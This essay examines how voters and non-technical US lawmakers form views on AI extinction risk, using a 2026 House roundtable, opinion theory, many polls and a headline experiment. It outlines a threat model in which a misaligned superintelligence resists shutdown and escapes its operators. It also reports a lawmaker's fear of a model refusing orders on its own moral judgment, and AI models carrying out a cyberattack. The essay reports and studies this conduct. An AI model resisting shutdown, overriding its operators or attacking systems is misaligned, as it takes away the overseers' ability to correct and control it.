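# How the Public and Non-Technical Politicians Come to Take AI Danger Seriously

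## What counts as taking AI danger seriously

Some of the people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence warn that it could escape human control and even kill everyone. The politicians who must decide how to respond mostly come from law, the military, teaching or business. They cannot check the warning themselves, and neither can most voters. Many politicians have still taken a public position since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, some alarmed and some dismissive.

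On April 16, 2026, members of two subcommittees of the US House Oversight Committee held an informal discussion of "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with seven guests from companies, universities and policy groups. The subcommittees' chairmen were Eric Burlison of Missouri and William Timmons of South Carolina, both Republicans. They said in their notice, the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), that they hoped to hear how AI could strengthen American dominance. Burlison's opening remarks, published in the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), were largely about China.

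The members had other concerns, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The session was less quiet than the title suggests, since Burlison's office had announced it a week ahead and promised a livestream. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were feeding sensitive government data to chatbots. Timmons asked whether the law should forbid AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might reach its own moral conclusion and stop American forces from using lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, brought up the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's energy consumption. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people in members' districts. Maxwell Frost of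 Florida, the youngest member of Congress, hoped for new cures and economic growth but doubted that Congress would act before there was a crisis.

Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said he did not think AI was going to kill us, though he also wanted serious federal funding for safety research. His case, in ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), was economic and military. If AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, the US economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045. If China won the race, it would gain leverage over America and probably better weapons. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at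 the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its edge if Congress ignored the national security side of AI. Spencer Overton, a law professor, reminded the members that voters looked to them, not to companies, for protection.

Most of the legislators' remarks were about leaks, deepfakes, electricity or unrest rather than the end of the world. Only Crane asked directly about destruction. McGuire talked about a weapon that won't obey, which is a small loss of control even if it disobeys because it is too scrupulous. At least one member, Burlison, had a technical background, having worked for years as a software engineer. He was also the most cheerful person in the Associated Press account, and compared one guest's automated factories to Star Trek. The event was an informal roundtable, so members did not have to vote on anything.

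### The warning and the dispute over it

Crane's question involves both loss of control and extinction risk, which people often confuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which could happen without humans going extinct. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans.

The argument that connects them is roughly as follows. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. They cannot reliably tell from those numbers how the system will act in a situation that nobody tested. If companies continue until they have superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and its goals differ somewhat from the ones they intended, it would have reason to stop people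 from switching it off, because it could not achieve those goals once it was off. It would also be better than its operators at hacking and persuasion, so they would lose control of it. It could then cause human extinction without any malice, if it pursued something that used up what people need to live.

Experts disagree about nearly every step. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies today's systems. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun has dismissed such fears as preposterous. People in the industry disagree too. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said in a statement that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of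 the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused worried people of having a "God complex", according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026).

Other critics doubt the motives behind the warnings more than the argument. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, says AT&T sought regulation in 1913 to get rid of its competitors and gained a seventy-year monopoly. Mark MacCarthy, who has studied antitrust policy for decades, told The National that the comparison does not quite fit today's AI industry, and he favors mandatory safety tests. Chilson may well be right about some companies' motives, but a self-interested warning can still be true. A legislator who consults experts will therefore get at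 least two answers and cannot check which expert is right.

### How people judge what they cannot check

The public and non-technical politicians mostly borrow their views on AI danger from people they trust. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people absorb arguments from politicians, experts and commentators, keep the ones that fit their existing loyalties, and answer questions with whatever comes to mind most easily. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted figure that people rely on instead of studying an issue themselves. For example, a union member follows an elite cue when he opposes a pension bill he hasn't read because his union opposes it. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson recommended that Congress defer in the same way, saying it was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the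 technology, as reported in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

Sometimes people have no view of their own and none to borrow, but they answer anyway. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that on some questions many of them changed sides seemingly at random. He later called an answer made up on the spot by someone with no settled view a non-attitude. For example, a neighbor who is asked whether the town should line its water mains with epoxy may say yes to be polite, then say no a month later. A member of Congress can also give a non-attitude when a reporter stops them in a corridor.

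A person may have a settled opinion on an issue but give it little weight when voting or setting priorities. That weight is called salience, and it is separate from which side the person takes. Nearly everyone wants the potholes on their street filled, for example, but hardly anyone switches parties over it. A poll showing that most people favor rules for AI is therefore a poor guide to how they will vote.

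Salience can jump overnight. *After Disaster* (Thomas Birkland, 1997) studies focusing events, the sudden and widely noticed events that push an issue up the political agenda. For example, residents may complain for years about a dangerous crossing but get a traffic light only the month after a car hits a child. A similar event happened with AI in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out a cyberattack. Within days, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill ready that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Bills usually take longer than that to write, so the incident probably did more to draw attention to the bill than to inspire it.

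In a much-cited essay written soon after the first Earth Day (Gupta, 2015), the economist Downs (1972) described what tends to come next as part of a five-stage issue-attention cycle. At first, only some experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is eager to fix it. In the third stage, people learn what sacrifices the fix would require. In the fourth, as Simonpoli (2023) summarizes it, some people lose heart, others feel threatened by the change, and others get bored. Interest fades, often just as a newer issue turns up. Finally, the issue settles into a limbo from which it occasionally returns. With AI, the drawbacks of acting came up early, as Burlison was warning about losing to China before any of his colleagues at the roundtable had said they were afraid.

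Public concern can have lasting effects even after it fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. This activity usually peaked during or just after the height of public concern. In the policy areas where they compared activity before and after a peak, it averaged 66 percent higher afterwards. The increase varied widely (in transportation it nearly disappears after adjusting for their final "decade", which ends in mid-1982), and a reorganized agency may do the same work as before. Their remark about timing seems more useful. If people discover the costs before the government has acted, the alarm may have no lasting effect, but if they discover them later, an agency already exists, with a budget and staff who will defend it.

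### Five steps of commitment

So it matters how far a politician got toward acting before the alarm faded. Ruth Haldane, an invented member of Congress, ran a hardware business before she won her seat and has just attended a briefing on loss of control of AI. If she gets as far as writing a bill, it would require outside tests of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

| Step | What Haldane does | What it costs her |
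|---|---|---|
| 1. Spoken reaction | Tells a reporter that the briefing frightened her | Almost nothing; she can drop the subject tomorrow |
| 2. Signed statement | Signs a letter asking party leaders to act | Her name on the record, in company |
| 3. Bill or order | Introduces her bill | Staff time, and a text that opponents can pick apart |
| 4. Recorded vote or spending | Votes for the bill, or for money to hire testers | A vote that a rival can use against her |
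| 5. Survival under opposition or a change of leader | Keeps to it when her party's new leader wants it gone | Favor, donations, possibly her seat |

A policy position is durable if it has reached at least a bill, an order or a vote and the politician still holds it a year later or after serious opposition. If Haldane introduces her bill in March and lets it die in October because a donor complained, she reached the third step, but her position was not durable. It would be durable if she reintroduced the bill while the donor was still complaining, even if the bill never passed. Calling a position durable does not imply approval of it. A colleague who heard the same briefing, thought it overblown and spent two years fighting for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, also holds a durable position.

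The scale has two weaknesses. Introducing a bill that has no chance of passing can be nearly as easy as giving a speech. Recent converts are also hard to assess, because a member who first introduced a bill in July or September 2026 cannot meet the one-year test before the second half of 2027. Until then, only serious opposition can show whether the member's position holds.

### What a spoken reaction is worth

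A single remark about AI danger is weak evidence that a politician takes it seriously. Politicians comment on dozens of subjects a week, and a remark made an hour after a frightening briefing may not reflect a settled opinion, or may repeat someone else's. Attention in Congress can also go on for a long time without producing a law. In February 2024, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a bipartisan task force on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that working groups and committees of this sort produced only basic proposals and road maps.

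But a politician's words can influence voters. Alarm from a politician is an elite cue, and a conservative voter who hears Crane ask about destruction learns that a conservative may ask that question. People can also hold politicians to what they have said. Ansari spoke in April about war, energy and the climate. In November she called for a pause in advanced AI development, a federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Her post on X is only the first step, but two bills already in Congress contain all three demands, so a constituent can now ask her whether she will vote for them. It is impossible to know whether anything she heard at the roundtable influenced her, because the September warnings and an election came in between.

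### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 30, 2023: Hundreds of AI researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- October 30 to November 2, 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosts a summit on AI safety.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
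- April 16, 2026: Members of two House subcommittees air their fears about AI at the roundtable.
- July 23, 2026: Lieu and Moran unveil the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 2026: A researcher leaves Anthropic with a public warning, and on the 23rd Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence.
- November to December 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections; any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses.

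## What the polls show and what they cannot show

Polls of Americans in September and October 2026 found far more worry than enthusiasm about AI. Shortly before, a researcher had left Anthropic with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news about the companies' calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many of the people polled in September had therefore recently heard about warnings from prominent people in AI, and the level of worry might have been lower in a quieter month.

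Each pollster asked about something slightly different. Public First, a London firm working for Politico, asked how great people thought the risk of destruction was, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is mostly about what people want done. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leads with concern about human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the AP-NORC results on the pace of AI development. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, and Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares that question with four others.

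| Poll | Interviews | Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15; 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (paraphrase) | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18; 2,051 adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? (paraphrase) | Most want it slower; "very few" want it stopped completely | CBS News |
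| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20; 1,277 adults, online | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? (paraphrase) | 73% safely, 23% ahead | The Straits Times |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30; adults nationwide | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
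| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults, online and by phone | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? (paraphrase) | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace | Labow |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | Is AI a good or a bad thing for society? (paraphrase) | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" | Roser |

The samples also differ. Some pollsters pick people at random, for instance by dialing random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. AP-NORC does this, and so did Ipsos for the ABC poll. YouGov ran the CBS poll as an opt-in poll, questioning people who had signed up for its panel and weighting their answers so that the sample resembled the country. Roser left out opt-in polls. He cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when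 Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question.

People who click through a survey without reading it inflate rare answers most, because few people choose them sincerely. So if Public First's respondents were also volunteers, its figure of 17 percent for those who thought destruction was "almost certain" may be too high. Landymore (2026) points out in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Trump and Harris voters chose that answer equally often, even though Harris voters were ten points more likely to see at least a moderate risk. Careless clicking would produce that pattern, but so would sincere fatalism in both parties.

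### Why 73 percent in one poll is 27 percent in another

In late May and early June 2026, 27 percent of registered voters told the magazine The Argument that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about human survival. The summer's events may explain some of the gap, but most of it is probably because the first poll asked about likelihood and the second asked about concern.

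Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill everyone could answer three polls differently without changing her mind. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, which puts her among its 73 percent. She would tell The Argument's pollster that extinction is not likely. Public First offers several options, and she might choose either "moderate" or "very small". Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is, whereas "likely" is only about probability. Quinnipiac's question also contains both "could" and "potentially", which makes it hard to answer with a flat no. Roser restates Quinnipiac's result as 73 percent of Americans believing there is a risk, which is fair as long as nobody takes it to mean a large risk.

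The reported figure also depends on which answers a journalist adds together. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37 percent called it significant or worse, close to the 38 percent who were "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll. The match may be coincidence, but a little over a third of the public seems a better estimate of serious alarm than 73 percent or 27 percent.

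The other items on a questionnaire can also change the answers. In a 2026 YouGov poll, between 76 and 84 percent of people were concerned about each of misinformation, privacy, government surveillance and children's development, but only 41 percent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Extinction may seem remote to people who have just been thinking about their privacy. But the wording may also have lowered the figure, because YouGov asked about technology in general, and about something that "will" happen rather than something that "could potentially" happen. To isolate the effect of the list, a pollster would have to give it to half of the respondents and ask the other half about extinction alone.

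The polls also differ in how many people give no opinion. Only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents avoided the question about survival. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent thought that AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 percent a positive one, while the other half were not sure or did not answer. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent said that AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 22 percent said they were not, leaving nobody undecided. The public's uncertainty about AI can't vary this much from poll to poll, so some of these polls must include answers from people who would have skipped the question if they could.

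When a poll offers a neutral or "not sure" answer, optimists seem to choose it more often than pessimists. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 55 percent said harm and 34 percent good. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. That left 52 percent who were more concerned, close to Quinnipiac's figure for harm, but only 9 percent who were more excited. Answers about the pace of AI show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent said "too quickly", nearly the same as AP-NORC's 64, although 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure. Fewer people in Pew's poll than in AP-NORC's thought the pace was about right or too slow. The Reuters/Ipsos question about society is an exception, since only 39 percent were negative, but on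 most of these questions the share of worried answers changes less with the wording than the share of optimistic ones.

### Answers that do not fit together

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely they considered several statements about the future of AI. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it.

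Since 61 percent of the sample agreed with one statement and 63 percent with the other, somewhere between 24 and 61 percent must have agreed with both. The minimum is 24 percent because the two figures add up to 124 percent, which is 24 points more than the whole sample.

The people in the overlap may hold consistent views. People can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, such as a bull, though the phrase "so intellectually advanced" makes this reading unlikely. "Somewhat likely" is also vague. A person with no idea which future is coming may call both somewhat likely and mean only that neither would surprise her. Her answers strictly contradict each other only if she takes "likely" to mean more than a 50 percent chance and also believes that AI would have to surpass humans before it could escape their control. The two futures would then be incompatible, so their chances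 couldn't add up to more than 100 percent.

Some respondents may have been agreeing with whatever the questioner proposed, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Majorities called all five statements in Android Central's account likely, from AI helping to cure cancer (60 percent) to AI destroying humanity (53 percent).

So the Yahoo poll is evidence of non-attitudes but not proof. Converse had stronger evidence because he interviewed the same people more than once and saw them switch sides. YouGov would have to interview its 1,770 respondents again to check for that. Even if many of them switched, their unease could be genuine, because a person can be sure that she distrusts AI and still make up an answer on the spot about how it will turn out.

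### What has changed since 2021

Since wording matters so much, the safest way to see a trend is to look at a question that one pollster has repeated. In May 2023, 54 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would threaten humanity, while 31 percent said it would help humanity, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The 73 percent from 2026 isn't directly comparable, because people were then rating how concerned they were, so the 19-point difference can't be read as a rise. Tech Newsday (2023) reported that 61 percent of 4,415 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in 2023 saw a potential threat to civilization. That figure can't be used to trace a trend either, because Reuters/Ipsos began asking its current question about AI's impact on society only in March 2026.

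Pew has the longest useful poll series. In November 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. The comparison isn't perfect, because in 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The change is still large, and all of it came before the OpenAI cyberattack in July.

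Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

The summer's alarming news seems to have changed opinion less. Quinnipiac repeated its question about good and harm in September, after the cyberattack, the resignation at Anthropic and the executives' appeals for a slowdown. The share expecting more harm fell from 55 to 53 percent, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34 percent. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who saw a negative impact rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, its highest yet. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin,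 the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, so the rise may be chance.

YouGov's polls for The Economist show that such figures can change within weeks. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71 percent for "too fast" in mid-May, and YouGov (2026) reported 65 percent two to three weeks later, though nothing obvious had happened in between to reassure people. YouGov has also tracked the fear of extinction. At the end of 2024, 36 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs. The 41 percent from 2026 may not be an increase, because that question was about "a technology" rather than AI.

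### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and few want to end it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few people wanted AI stopped completely, which is compatible with Quinnipiac's result because its "stop" option was temporary and applied only to powerful systems.

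Support for a pause depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent were in favor in the summer of 2025, when the question began with an elite cue, "Some experts have proposed". Public First instead gave an argument for each side in September 2026, and 48 percent said AI was good enough already and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted to continue for the sake of the benefits. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 question that also gave both sides, on which 47 percent leaned toward slowing down and 24 percent toward speeding up. The two balanced questions gave almost the same figure more than two years apart, although one was about pausing and the other about slowing. A politician who wants to gauge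 support before opponents start to argue back should probably look at the 48 percent, not the 67.

Most respondents in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted to slow its development. Both can happen only if China slows down too. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, nearly three quarters chose safety over staying in front. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

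People who support keeping AI under human control may be more worried about human misuse than about losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS found the same order. In 2025, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Someone who mainly fears hackers or a hostile state can support many kinds of AI rules without accepting the argument that superintelligence would escape its makers' control.

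### Who pays for the questions

Critics object that many polls on AI danger come from groups that want the public to be alarmed. One such group is the AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path". Vox reported that the institute hired YouGov to survey 1,118 people in September 2023, and 63 percent said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Asked whether to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China, 67 percent said yes and 14 percent said no. The institute also doesn't present its results neutrally. In its *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, its director, Daniel Colson, says that Americans want policymakers to put up "yield and stop signs".

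Support for caution does not shrink when someone else pays for the poll, as it should if sponsors were producing the result. In a 2025 poll Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose cause is American competitiveness, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 percent wanted speed at the expense of rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Both figures for caution are higher than the AI Policy Institute's 67 percent.

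But sponsors also decide which questions to ask and which results to publish. News organizations have mostly asked about the pace of AI development, jobs and safety in general, so much of the polling on a ban on superintelligence comes from people who want one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that people who know more about AI's abilities are more likely to support strong regulation. That finding helps the institute's case, but it has some independent support. In YouGov's poll at the end of 2024, 49 percent of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI feared that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. However, fear of AI may also lead people to read more about it.

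A bigger weakness, which the independent polls share, is that respondents give up nothing by favoring caution. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favor of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but slower development is not a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. A harder test would be to ask whether people would still support the standards if they meant higher prices or a smaller pension.

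### Party and age

In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 70 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 said AI posed risks to civilization, compared with 60 percent of Biden voters. In a September 2026 Public First poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The questions were different, so the exact reversal of the figures is a coincidence, but Democrats are now the more worried party in most polls.

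The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans varies a lot from poll to poll. In the Economist/YouGov poll of late May and early June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Yet CBS News, which also used YouGov and interviewed people within days of that poll, concluded that views on AI don't closely follow party.

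Trump spent September dismissing the warnings, and Zaller's theory predicts that his voters would follow him. The polls are consistent with that but can't establish it, because Democrats may also have become more suspicious of an industry they associate with Trump. More clearly, Republicans seem not to have followed him very far. More than half of them still thought AI was developing too fast, and 44 percent of Trump voters favored a pause.

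A pattern by age is harder to find. In the AP-NORC poll, 70 percent of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 percent of those 60 and over (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). A year earlier, older people looked more cautious. In that poll, 91 percent of baby boomers wanted companies to take AI slowly and get it right the first time, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025). The change may reflect the souring among young adults that Gallup noticed in 2026, or just the different questions.

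In Russia, older people are more worried than younger people about losing control of AI. The polling firm Russian Field and the website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from November 3 to 6, 2026, and asked whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 percent called them definitely justified and 41 percent rather justified, while 31 percent thought them exaggerated. The fears were called justified by 49 percent of people aged 18 to 29 and 68 percent of those over 60. The overall 59 percent is close to the 63 percent of Americans in the Yahoo poll who expected AI to escape control, but calling a fear justified is a weaker claim than calling the outcome likely, so Russians may be less worried than Americans.

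### How much the worry weighs

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 percent of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as important. That leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and ranked AI as important, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue, though this estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded.

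Nearly three quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they were more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter AI guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This question doesn't measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues, since a voter can truthfully prefer the candidate who favors guardrails and still vote for the other one because of grocery prices.

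Chapman University's annual survey of American fears compares AI with other dangers. In April 2026, 51.9 percent of respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials (61.1 percent) and a new world war (58 percent). The fear that AI would hurt the economy ranked seventh. Chapman had not asked about AI specifically before, so AI's first appearance in the top ten, reported in Gazzetta's Greek article *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, does not show that fear of AI has grown.

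People may tell pollsters they expect extinction and still rank AI low because their answer was a non-attitude, given without a settled opinion. They may also see no way for their vote to help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and the rest did not clearly favor either one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

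Jain thinks this could change quickly once people feel the damage in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The cyberattack in July was real, but it hit a company most voters had probably never heard of, and they could go on with their day.

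## Experiments on what changes minds

Polls can show that people are worried about AI, but not what made them worry. By September 2026 Americans had heard about a cyberattack, a resignation and several warnings from executives, so a poll could not isolate the effect of any one of them. In an experiment, researchers show a warning to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who did not see it. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike, so a difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from the warning.

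### Five headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment run three times in 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about harms AI already causes, or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

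People who had read the catastrophic headlines were more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in February and 0.25 higher in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. In June the researchers also used a ten-point scale, but the 0.31-point difference on it could easily be due to chance after they corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of those would look like real effects even if the headlines had no effect.

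So the effect is probably real but small, and it is not quite an effect on "concern". The question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can agree that AI is capable of causing a disaster without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

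### The distraction argument

They were mainly interested in the complaint that such headlines divert attention from harms that are already happening by talking about human extinction. A *Nature* editorial made this complaint in June 2023, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that a large enough disaster deserves attention even at low odds. A committee of Britain's House of Lords has made the complaint too, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

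Müller and Spielkamp give a fuller version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They first object to multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, because the result is larger than any harm to people alive today, so discrimination or surveillance can never come first. They also think the extinction warning suits AI companies, because the companies keep their profits if AI stays under control and profits no longer matter if it doesn't, so worrying about extinction costs them nothing now. Finally, they point to money and access, such as the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and the fellow it funded in the office of a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI.

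Seeing the catastrophic headlines mostly did not make ordinary readers care less about present harms, contrary to what the distraction argument would imply. In February, those who saw them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did (by 0.18 points out of five), and in June there was no clear difference. The one sign of distraction came in May, when they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction. In June they rated it 0.11 points higher, with a plausible range from about 0.2 lower to about 0.4 higher, so a drop as large as the one in May now looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

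Part of the argument still stands. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Müller and Spielkamp are mostly talking about foundations and committees. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not as an answer to what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself was careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

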